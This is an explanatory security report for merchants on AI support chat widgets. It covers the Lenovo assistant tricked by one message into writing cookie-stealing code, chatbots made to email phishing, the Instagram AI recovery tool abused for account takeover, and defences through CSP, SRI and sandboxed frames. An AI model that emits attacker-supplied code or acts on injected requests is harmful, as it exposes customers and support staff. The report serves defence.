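The conference reviewers who accepted the paper noted that neither defence had been tested against attackers who know about it and adapt. The experiments used deliberately simple attacks, so a determined attacker may succeed more often.

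### How far the study's results reach

The researchers excluded larger suppliers such as Zendesk. They expect these suppliers to be less prone to the flaws they found, but they did not test this, so the exclusion is not evidence that the larger suppliers are more or less secure.

The success rates also do not measure stolen data. In the experiments, the attacker obtained standing instructions, a short program, a misdirected alert or an advertisement for a rival's bottles, none of which contains a customer's address. To steal customer records through direct injection, an attacker needs both an assistant that can open other people's records and a server that does not check who is asking.

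One exception requires little or no skill from an attacker. Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that gave out email addresses and details of past customer-service conversations, which came from material that site owners had fed into the assistant. None of the plugins had a built-in way to filter out personal details, so a merchant who uploads old support tickets to improve the answers may be publishing those tickets.

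### What researchers have demonstrated on live assistants

The computer maker Lenovo used an assistant called Lena, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, to answer customers on its website. In August 2025 researchers showed that a single message could make Lena reply with working code, according to *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (Cybernews, 2025). Lenovo's system saved the reply and later displayed it without removing the code. When someone opened the conversation, their browser ran the code and sent out their session cookie, the small file that keeps a person logged in.

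The danger to Lenovo came from its own staff opening the chat. When a customer asks to speak to a person, the support agent who takes over loads the conversation. With the agent's cookie, an attacker could enter the support system and read other customers' chats. The model wrote the code to steal the cookie, but the theft also required a website that ran whatever the model wrote. This is an old flaw called cross-site scripting, and web developers have long known to prevent it by displaying outside text as plain text. Lenovo's developers apparently did not treat the model's replies as outside text.

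According to *Lenovo AI Chatbot Incident*, a post by the AI security vendor Adversa AI, Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August, two weeks after hearing of the flaw, and had protected its systems by 18 August. It is unclear whether anyone exploited the flaw before then, according to CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot*. Researchers demonstrated the flaw, but no theft is publicly known.

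Some incident counts do not separate vulnerabilities from actual thefts. The OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, classes the case as a realised incident with demonstrated harm. Anyone who uses such a monitor to count thefts will get too high a number.

The flaw from the plugin study also occurred at a large company, the train operator Eurostar, where a visitor could alter earlier messages in the chat (SiliconANGLE, 2025). CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* reports that the security company Pen Test Partners found four weaknesses in the assistant. In one, the server did not properly verify the identifiers of conversations and messages. Another let a visitor put code into the chat window, though it ran only in that visitor's own browser.

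Eurostar's assistant had no connection to sensitive customer data, and the company fixed the weaknesses before Pen Test Partners published them. Connecting the assistant to bookings is the natural next step for a travel company, and the consequences would have been more serious if Eurostar had done that before fixing the weaknesses. Pen Test Partners also had difficulty reporting them. It wrote in mid-June, heard nothing, and followed up by email and LinkedIn.

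Researchers have also exploited assistants' ability to send email. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti spent a few weekends testing companies' AI support assistants, many of which can email a customer a copy of the chat. Some did not properly check who was asking, and De Ceukelaire got them to send another person what amounted to a phishing message from the company's real support address.

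Companies paid De Ceukelaire more than $50,000 for reporting flaws of this kind. A phishing email from a shop's real address is more convincing than one from a forged address, and it can reach people who have never used the chat. A merchant can reduce this risk by turning off emailed transcripts or by asking the vendor to send them only to the address on the customer's account.

### What attackers have done

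Between 17 April and 31 May 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool that Meta had built to help people who were locked out. They asked the tool to send password-reset links for other people's accounts to email addresses they controlled, and it did. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. According to Gizmodo, the hijacked accounts included the one used by Barack Obama's White House.

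Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the AI tool worked as intended and that separate code, because of a bug, did not check whether the email address belonged to the account. News reports mostly describe the incident as hackers tricking a chatbot. Meta has an interest in defending its AI product, but its explanation is plausible and does not make the company look any better. If the attackers could get a reset link by asking for one, they did not need to override the assistant's instructions.

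Attackers did take over accounts, but the exact number is uncertain. Meta calls its figure for Nebraska an upper limit because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' owners, and the same presumably applies to the national total. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had seen, but they could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, were safe.

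The Instagram case is relevant to shops because account recovery is a common support task, and some of the custom tools in the plugin study appeared to offer it. If the lamp shop's assistant can reset passwords, the server should send the reset link only to the address already on the account. That check would protect customers even if an attacker fully controlled what the model wrote. Meta plans to add the same check before it brings its tool back.

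The largest known exposure of a retailer's AI conversations involved no manipulation of the model. *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs* (Fowler, 2026) reports that three databases were on the open internet with no password or encryption. They held about 3.7 million chat logs, call recordings and call transcripts from an assistant that handled scheduling and customer support. *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, also by Fowler, says the databases belonged to Sears Home Services and included names, postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. An open database exposes the people in it, but their data is stolen only if someone with bad intentions finds the database before it is closed.

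A password on the databases would have kept strangers out of the Sears data. The case is therefore weak evidence that generative AI brings risks traditional security practices can't address, although Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* (2026) presents it as such. The AI did affect the scale of the exposure, because an assistant that answers the phone as well as the chat can record and transcribe every call, which leaves the business with call recordings and transcripts to protect.

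## What can a Content Security Policy stop, and what does it let through?

A Content Security Policy (CSP), which Ticketmaster added after its breach, can limit what an altered chat script does in the shop's page. The policy is a set of rules on scripts and data that the shop's server sends to the customer's browser along with the page.

### How a browser applies the rules

In the current draft of the standard, W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a policy consists of directives, each of which names one kind of activity and lists what the shop permits. `script-src` covers scripts, and `connect-src` covers the connections that scripts open to send or fetch data. `default-src` is the fallback for any kind of loading that has no directive of its own in the policy, such as images or fonts.

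When the page tries to load something, the browser compares the address with the relevant list and blocks the request if nothing matches. Chrome for Developers' *Content Security Policy* gives the example of a script from an unlisted host, which the browser refuses to load. The browser also writes an error to the console, a log that developers can open. Customers normally notice nothing unless a feature they wanted stops working.

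A shop can approve scripts by host, naming the servers they come from. It can also approve them with a nonce, a random code that the shop's server creates each time it sends a page. The server puts the nonce in the policy and in the tag of each script it intends to include. If an attacker adds a script tag to the page, perhaps through a badly handled product review, the tag lacks the nonce and the browser won't run the script.

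Many scripts load further scripts, and the shop's server cannot put a code on tags added after the page reaches the browser. The keyword `'strict-dynamic'` solves this by approving scripts that an approved script adds. It also makes the browser ignore any list of script hosts. W3C designed it for sites that trust the scripts they load directly but cannot list everything those scripts load, and recommends avoiding it where possible.

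Script rules also ban inline code, which is code written directly into the page, and stop a script from taking text it has assembled or received and running it as code. The keyword `'unsafe-inline'` lifts the first ban, and `'unsafe-eval'` lifts the second.

The shop can have the browser enforce the policy or only report breaches. In report-only mode, the browser blocks nothing and reports each breach to an address the shop has set, so the shop can find mistakes in the policy before they break the checkout. Report URI's *Stripe Now Asks You to Attest That You've Deployed a CSP* recommends starting in this mode and enforcing the policy once the reports stop. Report URI sells a service that collects these reports, but W3C describes the same procedure.

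Merchants who can edit their pages but not their server's settings can put a policy in the page's HTML. However, report-only mode does not work there, so they cannot safely test a policy on real customers.

### A policy for the lamp shop

Suppose the lamp shop uses one chat vendor and one payment company, and sends this policy with every page. The host names are invented.

```
Content-Security-Policy:
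  default-src 'self';
  script-src 'self' https://widget.chat.example https://js.pay.example;
  connect-src 'self' https://api.chat.example https://api.pay.example;
  frame-src https://widget.chat.example https://js.pay.example;
  form-action 'self'
```

Here `'self'` means the shop's own origin. The page may run scripts from the shop, the chat vendor and the payment company, and may exchange data with the same three. It may show frames from the two outside companies. Images and everything else must come from the shop. `default-src` does not cover form submissions, so the last line stops the page from submitting forms to other sites.

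If someone adds a tag that points to a server not listed in the policy's `script-src`, the browser refuses to load the script. It also refuses if someone alters the chat vendor's own script to load more code from that server.

The browser runs an altered file from the vendor's host just as it would the genuine one, because the policy approves the host. The altered code then has the same access to the page as any other script in the shop's origin.

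**Data sent to an unlisted host.** If the altered script copies a card number and tries to send it to a server the policy doesn't list, the browser blocks the connection under `connect-src`. Requests for images and other files can also carry data out, and `default-src` blocks those. W3C warns that this protection is only as strong as the loosest list in the policy. A merchant who allows images from any host, perhaps to keep product photos from breaking, also lets the script send data to any host.

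**A Content Security Policy lets through data sent to a permitted service.** The payment company's server is on the lamp shop's list of permitted servers, so the browser allows the page's scripts to send any data to any account there. The shop has no way to permit only its own account.

The shop's Content Security Policy covers the shop's page. If the chat box is a frame loaded from the vendor's origin, the document inside it has its own policy, which the vendor writes.

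### Why chat widgets push merchants towards loose policies

The lamp shop's policy is stricter than the policies many real chat vendors tell their customers to use. Candebat's *Using Intercom with Content Security Policy* gives Intercom's customers two options.

One option is a nonce-based policy that includes `'strict-dynamic'` and `'unsafe-eval'` but has neither `connect-src` nor `default-src`. A merchant who copied it exactly would let Intercom's script load more code from any host, run text as code and send data to any server. The instructions for Fin, an AI support agent, begin with the same kind of policy, also including `'unsafe-eval'`.

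The other option is a list of approved hosts, with three entries for scripts and 23 for connections. Some of the connection entries are wildcards, which approve every server under a domain. Intercom says it added them so that the chat can connect to more servers as the service grows. A merchant can shorten the list by leaving out other regions' servers. The connection entries all appear to belong to Intercom, so this option restricts an altered script far more than the nonce policy does.

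Zendesk's *Content Security Policy (CSP) support* also recommends a nonce and does not guarantee that its widget will work under other kinds of policy. Its fallback list has wildcards for Zendesk's own servers and for those of Twilio, which handles calls and messages, and Sentry, which collects error reports. Merchants with separate rules for scripts and connections have to add every host to both, which approves a server as a source of code even if the widget only needs to send data to it.

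Extra features lengthen the list of allowed servers. With the chat vendor Trengo, for example, phone calls and screen sharing each add another company's servers, according to its *Content Security Policy (CSP)*.

The chat vendor Crisp asks for less, with a sample policy that permits only Crisp's own domains and does not need `'unsafe-eval'`. Its instructions, updated in July 2026, list the four hosts the chat requires separately from those for optional features, so a merchant can write a narrower policy than the sample. The sample lacks `default-src`, and a merchant who uses it needs to add that directive. W3C says that a policy without `default-src` cannot prevent exfiltration, because some kinds of request fall under no other directive.

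Intercom, Zendesk and Crisp all ask merchants to allow inline styles, the formatting instructions that give the chat box its colours. In Intercom Community's *How to implement CSP with Intercom?*, a support engineer told customers in 2024 that the messenger might not display properly without them, and a customer objected that allowing them was a security risk. They do carry some risk, but much less than inline scripts, because styles can't run a program. Merchants who use the AI chatbot vendor SiteSpeakAI can avoid giving this blanket permission by putting a nonce on the widget's styles, according to SiteSpeakAI's *Content Security Policy*.

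Tag managers loosen policies in much the same way. Google recommends a nonce for Google Tag Manager, and some Tag Manager features need `'unsafe-eval'`. According to the documentation for Discourse, a forum software maker, `'strict-dynamic'` automatically trusts any script loaded through the tag manager. Merchants may find that convenient, but it lets anyone who can edit the tag manager's settings add code to the site without changing the policy.

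#### What nonces are for

Vendors have a good reason to recommend nonces. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, a 2016 paper by Lukas Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google, criticised policies that approve scripts by host. Google researchers found that an attacker could bypass the script lists in 75.81% of policies, according to *Content Security Policy (CSP) with Nginx*. W3C now describes a policy built on nonces or fingerprints as an effective defence against cross-site scripting, the flaw in Lenovo's support system. The code in the Lenovo assistant's reply would have had no nonce, so a strict policy on the support agent's page would probably have blocked it.

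A Content Security Policy that relies on nonces doesn't block an altered chat script, because the merchant has put a nonce on the script's tag. The browser runs the altered script as it would the original, and `'strict-dynamic'` extends the same permission to any script it loads.

The table compares the lamp shop's policy with Intercom's nonce policy. The browser can send the reports mentioned in the table only if the shop has set an address for them.

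| Event | Lamp shop's policy, enforced | Lamp shop's policy, report-only | Intercom's nonce policy, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger adds a script tag for an unlisted host | Blocked | Runs, with a report | Blocked |
| Someone alters the chat script at its permitted host | Runs | Runs, no report | Runs |
| The altered script loads more code from an unlisted host | Blocked | Runs, with a report | Runs |
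| The altered script runs text as code | Blocked | Runs, with a report | Runs |
| The altered script sends data to an unlisted host | Blocked | Sent, with a report | Sent |
| The altered script sends data to a permitted service | Sent | Sent, no report | Sent |

A merchant can combine the two approaches by keeping the vendor's nonce policy and adding a second policy that lists the permitted hosts. When a site sends two policies, the browser allows only what satisfies both. The merchant has to compile the list of hosts and keep it up to date.

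### Skimming through Stripe and Google Tag Manager

In June 2026, attackers ran a skimming campaign using only services that shops commonly permit. Sansec's *Magecart skimmer turns Stripe into a malware command server* (2026) describes how they got a Google Tag Manager container into shops' pages. A container is the bundle of scripts that the tag manager delivers to a site. This one was genuine and came from Google's own server, but it belonged to the attackers.

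On checkout pages, the container fetched the skimmer's code from a customer record in the attackers' own account with Stripe, the payment company. When a shopper clicked the checkout button, the skimmer copied their card number, expiry date, security code, name, billing address and contact details. The container then saved these details in the same Stripe account as if they were a new customer. A related version used one of Google's database services instead of Stripe.

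The browser contacted no suspicious server. A policy that allowed Google Tag Manager and Stripe's main server would have let the container load and the stolen card data leave, for the same reason that the lamp shop's policy lets through data sent to its payment company. Report-only mode would not have flagged either step.

The Stripe record was dated 24 December 2025, so Sansec thinks the campaign had probably been running since at least then. Sansec does not say how many shops or cards it affected. Criminals had used Google's service for skimming well before that date, as the title of Recorded Future's *Threat Actors Continue to Abuse Google Tag Manager for Payment Card e-Skimming* (2022) indicates.

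#### Where a stricter policy would have helped

Sansec's description of the code indicates that an enforced CSP without `'unsafe-eval'` would have stopped the skimmer from running, even with both hosts permitted. The container ran the skimmer as text, which W3C's rules forbid unless the policy includes that keyword. A merchant who had added it for a chat widget or a tag manager feature would have lost this protection. Sansec, which recommends its own scanner and blocking product, presents the campaign more broadly as one that gets past CSP.

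Some shops could also have left Stripe's main server off their list of permitted servers. Stripe's card forms need that server, according to Report URI's summary of Stripe's guidance. But Stripe's *Integration security guide* shows that merchants who use Checkout, Stripe's ready-made payment page, need to permit only Checkout's separate server. Sansec says that shops allow the main server by default. A merchant who permitted only the servers for the product in use might have stopped the skimmer from loading and from sending out card details.

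The skimmer looked for card fields in the checkout pages of Magento and Adobe Commerce, two closely related shop systems. It read those fields from the shop's own page, so it could not have read card fields inside a payment company's frame. Adobe's *Content security policy overview* says that, by default since version 2.4.7, Adobe Commerce enforces a policy on payment pages and uses report-only mode elsewhere. Whether that default would have stopped this skimmer depends on which hosts and keywords each shop had added to the policy.

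These settings would have interrupted the campaign at points where its code depended on a permission that many shops do not need, but none of them makes a permitted service safe in general.

### Would a policy have stopped the Optimizely attack?

Helme claims that an appropriate enforced policy could have blocked "key parts of the attack". The claim comes from a company that sells CSP monitoring, so it is worth checking against what the malicious code did.

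In most of the altered snippets, the attacker had added only a short piece of code that loaded the main program from an outside server. Under a policy that lists permitted script hosts, the browser would have run the short piece, because it came from Optimizely's host, but refused to fetch the main program. Helme's claim is sound for those snippets. The main program contained the card skimmer and the wallet swapper, so a site with such a policy would have avoided most of the harm.

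Helme also found a version that carried a full copy of the program as text, which it would run as code if the outside server was unavailable. The attacker evidently expected some sites or browsers to block that server. A policy would also have stopped this version, unless the policy included `'unsafe-eval'`.

Whether a CSP would have helped therefore depends largely on what "appropriate" means. A nonce policy like Intercom's, with `'strict-dynamic'` and `'unsafe-eval'`, would have allowed both versions to run if the merchant had approved Optimizely's script. It would also have let the stolen card data out, since it doesn't limit where data can be sent. A company could have enforced the kind of CSP its vendors recommend and still had no protection that day.

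### How common are strict policies?

About a fifth of websites send a CSP, but most of those policies do little to control scripts. Web Almanac's *Security* chapter for 2025 found a CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found policies on 170,057 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded (20.8%), more than double the number four years earlier. It counted another 9,979 entries for report-only policies.

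Many sites use a policy for other purposes, such as making the browser use encrypted connections or keeping their pages out of frames on other sites. None of the six most common complete policies listed in the Web Almanac restricts which hosts scripts can come from or where data can go, and together these six make up about 59% of policies on desktop and 66% on mobile. Three-quarters of all policies are no longer than 86 characters. The lamp shop's policy, with just two outside companies, is nearly three times that length.

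Of the policies with script rules, 92% include `'unsafe-inline'` and 77% include `'unsafe-eval'`. The first figure overstates the problem somewhat, because browsers ignore `'unsafe-inline'` when the policy also has a nonce, as about 20% do. Browsers still honor `'unsafe-eval'` in that case. The Stripe skimmer had to run text as code, which `'unsafe-eval'` allows, so roughly three-quarters of these policies would have permitted that step.

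Helme reports lower shares, 46.8% for `'unsafe-inline'` and 41.9% for `'unsafe-eval'`, but these are shares of all policies, including the many with no script rules, so they do not show that policies have improved since the Web Almanac's count. Only 4.8% of the policies in Helme's crawl have reporting set up, so most merchants with a policy would not know if the browser blocked an attack.

*Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026), a paper on advertising technology, describes a more direct test. In September 2026, its crawler visited the front pages of the 10,000 most popular sites and tried to start a small program in WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in a browser. On about 3.7% of the sites, the site's policy blocked the program. Under W3C's rules, a policy blocks WebAssembly only if it has script rules and lacks `'unsafe-eval'`, so those sites would also have refused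 to run text as code. The true share of sites that refuse to run text as code is probably somewhat higher, since a site can allow WebAssembly and still refuse this.

All three counts may miss the pages that matter most to a shop. Helme's crawler checks only home pages, and Helme says that many of Report URI's customers use a policy only in sensitive areas such as accounts and payments. The crawls are therefore good evidence that strict policies are rare across the web, but weaker evidence that they are rare at checkouts.

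Merchants are only partly to blame for loose policies. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites an earlier experiment which found that 86% of sites could not have adopted a policy without `'unsafe-inline'`, because scripts on their pages added their own inline code. Even a merchant who cleans up the shop's code cannot rewrite a vendor's script. In *Content Security Policy blocking the chat widget* (2022), for example, a customer told Zendesk that its chat widget produced errors under a policy without `'unsafe-eval'`.

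### What a policy is worth against an altered chat script

An enforced policy that lists permitted hosts would have made some of the best-known attacks much less harmful. Inbenta's altered script sent the details of Ticketmaster's customers to a foreign domain that Ticketmaster had no reason to permit. A policy that limited where the payment page could send data would probably have blocked those transfers from the first day. With reporting switched on, Ticketmaster would also have learned the domain's name in February, four months before a test payment revealed it.

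A CSP provides this protection by limiting where the page can send data and what further code it can run, so a merchant should check for those limits first. The policy should be enforced, include a `default-src` and a short `connect-src`, and leave out `'unsafe-eval'`. If the chat vendor says its widget needs `'unsafe-eval'`, the merchant can test whether the chat works without it, because the vendor's instructions may cover features the shop does not use.

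Even a good policy leaves the altered script running. Without contacting an unlisted server, the script can still put a false message in the chat, show a fake payment form or replace the bank details on an invoice page. The Stripe campaign shows that an attacker can also design an attack around the services that shops usually permit. A CSP is therefore more useful against an attacker who targets thousands of sites with the same code than against one who has studied a particular shop.

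A policy also needs upkeep. When a chat vendor moves to new servers, the chat stops working in every shop whose policy lists only the old ones. A merchant who relies on chat for sales may respond by permitting far more than the vendor needs, and the extra permissions are likely to stay because an overly loose policy doesn't visibly break anything.

Keeping the policy strict is most worthwhile on the checkout page, where customers' details are most valuable and the shop needs the fewest outside services. Stripe's guide advises merchants to minimise JavaScript from other sites because it makes their security depend on those sites. If the lamp shop leaves the chat and the tag manager off that page, its list of allowed sources shrinks to the shop itself and the payment company, which makes the policy easier to keep strict.

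## Can a merchant fix the script's contents or confine the widget?

A Content Security Policy approves a chat script by its address or by a nonce on its tag, so the browser still runs the script after someone has altered it. A merchant can prevent this by having the browser run only the version of the file that the merchant has recorded, but this rarely suits chat widgets because vendors change them so often. The merchant can also put the widget in a frame from another origin, which protects the shop's page much better but takes some development work and leaves the assistant without access to the page the customer is viewing.

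### How the browser checks a script

Subresource Integrity (SRI), which the ICO thought Ticketmaster should have considered, uses a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash, so the hash can reveal whether the file has been altered. W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026) points out that an encrypted connection shows only that the browser has reached the right server. Someone who controls that server can still change the file.

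To use SRI, the lamp shop's developer calculates the fingerprint of the chat script and writes it into the tag that loads the script. The address here is invented.

```
<script src="https://widget.chat.example/chat-3.2.1.js"
        integrity="sha384-[fingerprint of the file]"
        crossorigin="anonymous"></script>
```

Each time a customer opens the page, the browser downloads the script, calculates its fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprint in the tag. The browser runs the script only if the two match. Otherwise, it treats the file as a failed download. The shop's own code can detect the failure and show something else, such as an email address.

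The browser's CORS rules also require the vendor's server to send a header that lets other sites read the file. Without the header, the browser refuses even a genuine script. *Embedded widget and Subresource Integrity (SRI)* (EmployeeOfTheYear, 2024), a post on the forum of the support-software company Freshworks, describes adding a fingerprint to a Freshworks widget and getting an error because this header was missing.

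According to WebDX's *Subresource integrity*, Chrome and Firefox supported SRI by early 2017, but Safari and Microsoft's Edge added it only in spring 2018. Inbenta's altered script was already on Ticketmaster's payment page before then, so SRI could not have protected every customer. If Ticketmaster had put the clean script's fingerprint in the page, browsers that supported SRI would have blocked the altered version from the first day.

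HTTP Archive found SRI on 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages in 2025, each up around 2.5 percentage points from the year before. But a page can use SRI for one script and leave dozens unchecked. The scripts with fingerprints come mostly from Google and public libraries of reusable code, and none of the top hosts is recognisably a chat vendor.

### Why chat scripts break the check

An integrity hash makes the browser block any changed version of the script, whether the change is a vendor's bug fix or an attacker's code. *Using an integrity hash*, a post on Zoom's developer forum, describes a company that added Zoom's chat to a client's online banking site. The banking provider required a hash, and the company supplied one. The chat soon stopped working because Zoom had updated the script, and the same thing happened again later.

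Vendors often update their chat widgets. Zendesk's list of changes for April 2026 includes a viewer for help articles, better support for screen readers and a bug fix. eMarketeer, a marketing company, does not support SRI for the scripts it supplies. It says that with SRI, customers would have to edit their sites after every release, however small.

The check also covers only the file named in the tag, and many widgets start with a small loader that fetches everything else. Auvious, a chat vendor, advises customers against SRI for this reason in its guide *Versioning & integrity*. Its loader is about 13 KB and fetches around 4 MB of modules, so a fingerprint on the loader would check about 0.3% of the code. The merchant cannot simply add fingerprints to the rest, because the vendor's code inserts the tags for those files while the page is running, as Report URI's *Integrity Policy* notes.

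SRI would also have been impractical in two of the earlier attacks. Polyfill sent different browsers different code, so no single fingerprint could have matched every version. Optimizely's snippet contains the customer's own experiments, so it changes whenever the customer edits one.

eMarketeer also argues that SRI cannot help if an intruder gets into the vendor's build system, which is only half right. The browser would refuse the intruder's file like any other changed file. The merchant is at risk if they take the malicious file for a normal release and record its fingerprint.

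Other vendors have told customers much the same as Auvious, though mostly in forum replies that may be out of date:

- **Genesys.** Wilkinson, in *Advice regarding using Sub Resource Integrity (SRI) checking*, asked about SRI for Genesys's web chat. The reply was that the file has no proper version numbers, so a check would be unreliable. The file's name is `jsapi-v1.js`, according to *Chat Snippet with integrity hash*, so a merchant should not assume that a "v1" in an address means the contents never change.
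- **HubSpot.** In *Subresource integrity check*, a customer says that clients were failing security assessments because HubSpot did not use SRI. Another contributor says there is no way to use it with HubSpot's embedded forms.
- **Intercom.** In *Unsafe Implementation Of Subresource Integrity*, Intercom says that customers cannot add SRI to the help centres it hosts for them, and that the risk is low because Intercom owns both domains involved. That reasoning does not extend to a chat script on a shop's page, where the merchant owns one domain and the vendor owns the other.

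### Numbered versions

A vendor can make SRI workable by publishing each release at its own address and never changing that file. The merchant can then record the fingerprint of one release and stay on it until they have tested the next. Slim CD, a payment company, has told developers that it will put version numbers in the names of its script files and publish the latest file's fingerprint.

If the vendor serves every version of the file from the same address, the merchant has to change the fingerprint at the moment the file changes. A reply in *Sub-resource Integrity(SRI) and Launch*, about Adobe's tag manager, says that customers who use Adobe's hosting cannot avoid a period when the fingerprint and the file don't match. W3C's rules let a tag list two fingerprints, and the browser will accept a file that matches either. A merchant could therefore cover that period by listing both the old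 and new fingerprints, but would need the new one before the release.

The main drawback of staying on one version is missing security fixes. Auvious says its normal addresses always deliver the current release, so customers get fixes without doing anything. A merchant who stays on version 3.2.1 gets none until someone edits the tag. If the vendor fixes a flaw like the one in Lenovo's assistant and describes it in the release notes, attackers can read how the old version fails while the shop still uses it. The vendor may also change its servers so that old versions stop working.

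### A copy on the merchant's own server

The merchant can instead download the script and serve it from the shop's own site. An intruder at the vendor then cannot change what customers receive. Some vendors allow this. In *Hosting genesys widgets locally*, MJ asked whether a client could keep the Genesys widget libraries on its own web server, and was told that it could.

A copied script misses security fixes just as a numbered version does, and the merchant also has to fetch each new release. Copying the first file may achieve little if it is a loader that still gets the rest of the widget from the vendor. A developer can check where the scripts come from by opening the chat with the browser's network tools running. Automatically downloading the vendor's latest file every night is no safer than linking to it, because an altered file would be copied too.

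Some shop software adds fingerprints to scripts on the shop's own system. Adobe's *Subresource Integrity* says Adobe Commerce and Magento Open Source have done this since version 2.4.7, though by default only on payment pages. The feature does not cover scripts the browser fetches from a chat vendor.

Numbered versions and copied scripts both suit a shop with a developer who reads the vendor's release notes. If a shop has no such developer, the widget will probably stay on its old version for years.

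### Reports of changed fingerprints

Browsers can also report scripts' fingerprints without blocking anything. The merchant adds a keyword such as `'report-sha256'` to the script rules in a CSP, and the browser sends a report on each script file it loads. Weiss (2024) proposed the feature for Chrome in *Intent to Ship*, mainly to help sites keep an inventory of their scripts. Weiss (2025) adds in *Implement CSP Hash Reporting keywords* that sites can use the reports to check whether they could turn on SRI without breaking anything. SRI might work for a chat script whose fingerprint has stayed the same for three months, but it won't work for one that changes every week.

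Because the reports come from customers' browsers, they can reveal differences that test visits might miss. When Inbenta was serving both a clean and an infected version of its script, reports from thousands of customers could have shown two fingerprints for the same file.

The browser reports a script's fingerprint only if the script comes from the shop's own origin or is loaded with the CORS permission that SRI also needs. For a chat script pasted in the usual way, the merchant receives only the script's address, which normally stays the same when someone alters the file.

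A new fingerprint also doesn't show who changed the script. CentralCSP's *CSP hashes* acknowledges that a routine release and a compromise look alike, and suggests asking the vendor which it was. CentralCSP sells script monitoring, so it has no reason to play down what the reports can do. If a widget changes every week, nearly all the alerts will be false alarms, and a busy merchant may stop reading them. Report URI's *Newsletter* (2026) said in April that the company planned to show customers what had changed between versions, but someone would still have to understand the code.

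On a page with 75 third-party scripts, the median for globally popular sites, 1,000 page views could produce 75,000 reports. CentralCSP recommends keeping only a sample or a summary of them.

Monitoring cannot block security fixes or break the chat, but an altered script keeps running until someone acts. Helme first saw the malicious Optimizely code at 04:21 UTC, when few small European shops would have had anyone awake to read an alert.

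### Which browsers support these features

Merchants who already use SRI can add an integrity policy, a header that makes the browser block any script whose tag has no fingerprint. *Subresource Integrity*, a page on the web developer reference site MDN, recommends starting with the report-only version, which lists those scripts but lets them run. Because the policy accepts fingerprints the merchant didn't choose, it is better at finding scripts the merchant overlooked than at stopping a hostile one. Enforcing the policy would break a widget that adds further scripts without fingerprints.

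| Feature | Chrome | Safari | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | Since 2015 | Since 2018 | Since 2017 |
| Integrity policy for scripts | Since version 138 | Since version 26.0 | Since version 145 |
| Reports of script fingerprints | Since version 133 | Since version 18.4 | No |
| Signature check | Since version 141 | No | No |

Chrome has supported integrity policies since version 138, released on 24 June 2025 (Chrome for Developers, *Chrome 138*, 2025). Safari has supported them since version 26.0, according to WebKit, the project that develops its engine. Firefox turned them on by default in version 145 (Mozilla developer tschuster, *Enable Integrity-Policy header by default on release*), but it could not send reports to a site's server until version 149 (MDN, *Firefox 149 release notes for developers (Stable)*). Safari's reports have been unreliable. In January, Helme (2026) found that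 Safari was reporting a script on Report URI's site even though its fingerprint was correct.

CentralCSP's *report-sha256 keyword* says that neither Safari nor Firefox supports fingerprint reports, but Apple's *Safari 18.4 Release Notes* (2025) list them as a new feature, and Apple is the better authority on its own browser.

The signature check may eventually suit chat widgets better than fingerprints do. Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 141* explains that the vendor signs its script with a secret key and the merchant records the matching public key. The vendor can release updates without breaking the check, and the browser blocks any file that was altered on its way to the customer, as AppsFlyer's and Okendo's scripts were. If Optimizely's own system had signed each snippet automatically, the check would not have helped its customers, because the system would have signed the attacker's code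 too. Vendors also have to adopt the method, and WebDX's *Signature-based resource integrity* lists support only in Chrome and Edge.

### Putting the whole widget in a frame

Many chat boxes already sit in a frame, but the vendor's script usually runs in the shop's page itself. To confine the widget, the merchant has to move that script into a frame too. Some vendors offer the chat as a page of its own, which the merchant can frame directly. Otherwise, the merchant can create a nearly empty page that loads the vendor's script, host that page on a different domain, and frame it.

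A subdomain of the shop is also a different origin, but its scripts can read any cookie that the shop has set for the whole domain and left open to scripts. A separate domain avoids this. The lamp shop's page might contain this frame, again with an invented address.

```
<iframe src="https://lamp-chat.example/"
        sandbox="allow-scripts allow-same-origin allow-forms allow-popups"
        title="Chat"></iframe>
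```

If the chat widget is confined to a page that contains only the chat, an altered script can read the conversation but not the shop's address form, basket or account page. This protection works however often the vendor updates the widget and however many modules it loads, so the merchant has no fingerprints to maintain and gets security fixes as usual. The altered script could still post a chat message asking for a card number, and some customers would type it in.

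The `sandbox` attribute adds further limits, and each keyword in it lifts one of them:

- `allow-scripts` lets the chat program run.
- `allow-same-origin` lets the frame keep its own origin, and with it the cookies and storage that many widgets use to remember a conversation.
- `allow-forms` lets the chat submit forms.
- `allow-popups` lets links open in new tabs.

The lamp shop has not given the widget permission to change the outer page's address, so an altered script cannot send the customer's tab to another site. Camera and microphone access require a separate `allow` attribute, which a text chat does not need.

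Merchants should not use this sandbox for a chat page hosted on the shop's own origin, because `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin` together would let the chat page's code read the shop's page and remove the sandbox.

HTTP Archive reports that use of the sandbox attribute rose from 20.0% in 2024 to 22.7% in 2025, but does not make clear whether it counted pages or frames. On mobile, 98.5% of sandboxed frames allow scripts and 97.8% have `allow-same-origin`, which means most have both. That combination is reasonable for content from another origin, so the figures do not show how many frames are properly confined.

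### What the assistant loses, and what the shop can pass in

An assistant confined to a frame cannot identify the product a customer is viewing, because by default the browser sends it the shop's domain but not the product page's full address. It also cannot read the basket, add items to it, or offer help when a customer pauses over the delivery form.

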